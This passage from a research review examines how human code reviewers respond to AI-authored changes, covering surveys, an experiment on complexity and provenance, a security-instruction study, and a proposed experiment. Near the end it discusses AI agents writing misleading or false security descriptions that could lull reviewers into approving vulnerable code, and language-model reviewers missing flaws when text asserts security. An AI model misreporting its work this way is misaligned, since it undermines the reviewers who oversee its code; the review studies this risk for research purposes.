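| Approve mainly after reasoning through critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Few practitioners said they approve a change mainly because of an explanation, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and the difference between the two cases was not significant (p = .074). When an AI had written the change, they gave lower priority to learning its purpose from the description and higher priority to running the code. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." If reviewers work the way they say they do, a false description should do little harm.

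These answers may overstate how careful reviewers are. Respondents may report what they think a good reviewer should do. The survey also asked matched questions about human and AI authors, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. Even a reviewer who doesn't treat the description as evidence may use it to choose which file to open first.

Other surveys have found similar caution. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it than if a person had, even when it had passed automatic tests. For high-risk changes, they were reluctant even when the author was human. But the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a person, so the paper reports the differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

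In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46 percent of surveyed developers were concerned that overreliance on AI makes reviews shallower. The developers offered helpful strategies for the other serious problems they reported, but not for this one.

### What reviewers do in an experiment

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. They varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and whether the revision was correct. Because some revisions were incorrect, they could measure overreliance, which studies that count only accepted pull requests cannot do.

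Developers accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The human and AI labels had no detectable effect on their decisions, and the effect of complexity did not clearly depend on the label.

The survey and the experiment are hard to reconcile if practitioners' reported caution is a general response to AI authorship. Practitioners may ask for more evidence in principle but forget to when reviewing a particular piece of code. The tasks also differed. The experiment used proposed revisions, which are small changes that reviewers can accept with a single action, whereas the survey asked about whole pull requests, where reviewers may also care about who will maintain the code. There could also have been a real difference between the labels that was too small for the experiment to detect.

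Rahman and colleagues report that earlier experiments also had mixed results. In a 2020 study by Huang, Leach and colleagues, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labeled as machine-written. Tang, Chen and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were repairing, and these participants put more effort into some kinds of checking. Telling people that code comes from an AI may therefore change how they inspect it without reliably changing what they accept.

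The effect of complexity fits the view that people accept wrong answers because checking them takes effort. Singh and colleagues had predicted that reviewers would rely more on a ready-made suggestion when the code was complex. By itself, the rise in F doesn't show that reviewers' judgment got worse.

The experiment's result suggests that descriptions could matter most for large, complicated changes, although the experiment didn't vary explanations. Reviewers of these changes have the most to gain from a description of the code, but they are also the least able to tell whether it leaves something out.

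### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a short instruction can direct reviewers' attention towards security. They asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote sensitive user data to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

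One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to focus on security. Two of those groups also had to work through a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a version with seven items that all applied to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
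| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61 percent, but its counts, 28 of 41, make it 68.)

The instruction raised the average detection rate for the two flaws from 12 to 54 percent, a little over fourfold. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received it as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone, although the groups of about 40 people may have been too small to show a moderate benefit.

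Reviewers' accounts help explain the pattern. One reviewer who did not receive the instruction and missed the logging flaw had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Another expected a separate security assessment. The instruction corrects this kind of inattention, but neither it nor a checklist gives reviewers knowledge they lack. One reviewer with a checklist had considered MD5 a good choice and "wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable".

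If one sentence can make reviewers pay more attention to security, a description of the code might make them pay less. An agent could truthfully write that this code hashes (scrambles) passwords before storing them. A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is too weak for passwords might then consider password storage settled. The experiment included no such description, so this is a guess.

Because everyone reviewed vulnerable code, the experiment also can't show whether the instruction helped reviewers tell vulnerable code from secure code or only made them more suspicious. The effect may fade if the same instruction appears before every review, as Bo and colleagues expect to happen with reminders to verify AI advice. Even with the instruction, reviewers missed the logging flaw more than half the time.

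### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI's description of vulnerable code and measured whether human reviewers then approved the code. Of the closest experiments, the one with code comments used only correct code, and the one with bogus patch claims varied what students heard about the tool rather than about the code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that language models acting as reviewers detected far fewer vulnerabilities when the accompanying text presented the code as secure, but people may respond differently.

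Researchers also don't know how often agents make false security claims in real pull requests. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) is a plan for a study of how authors refer to vulnerabilities in pull requests, but it leaves for future work whether those references are incorrect or unsupported.

A direct test would need a sound and a vulnerable version of the same change. Some reviewers would see no description, others a neutral summary, and others an assurance that the code is secure. H would be the share of reviewers who approved the sound version, and F the share who approved the vulnerable one. If an assurance raised F from 50 to 65 percent, researchers would need about 170 reviewers of the vulnerable version in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

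The experiment could also include a specific, accurate description, such as "the agent deleted the sort-column check." If F fell with this description but rose with the general assurance, agents could make reviews safer by listing the protections they changed instead of declaring the code secure.
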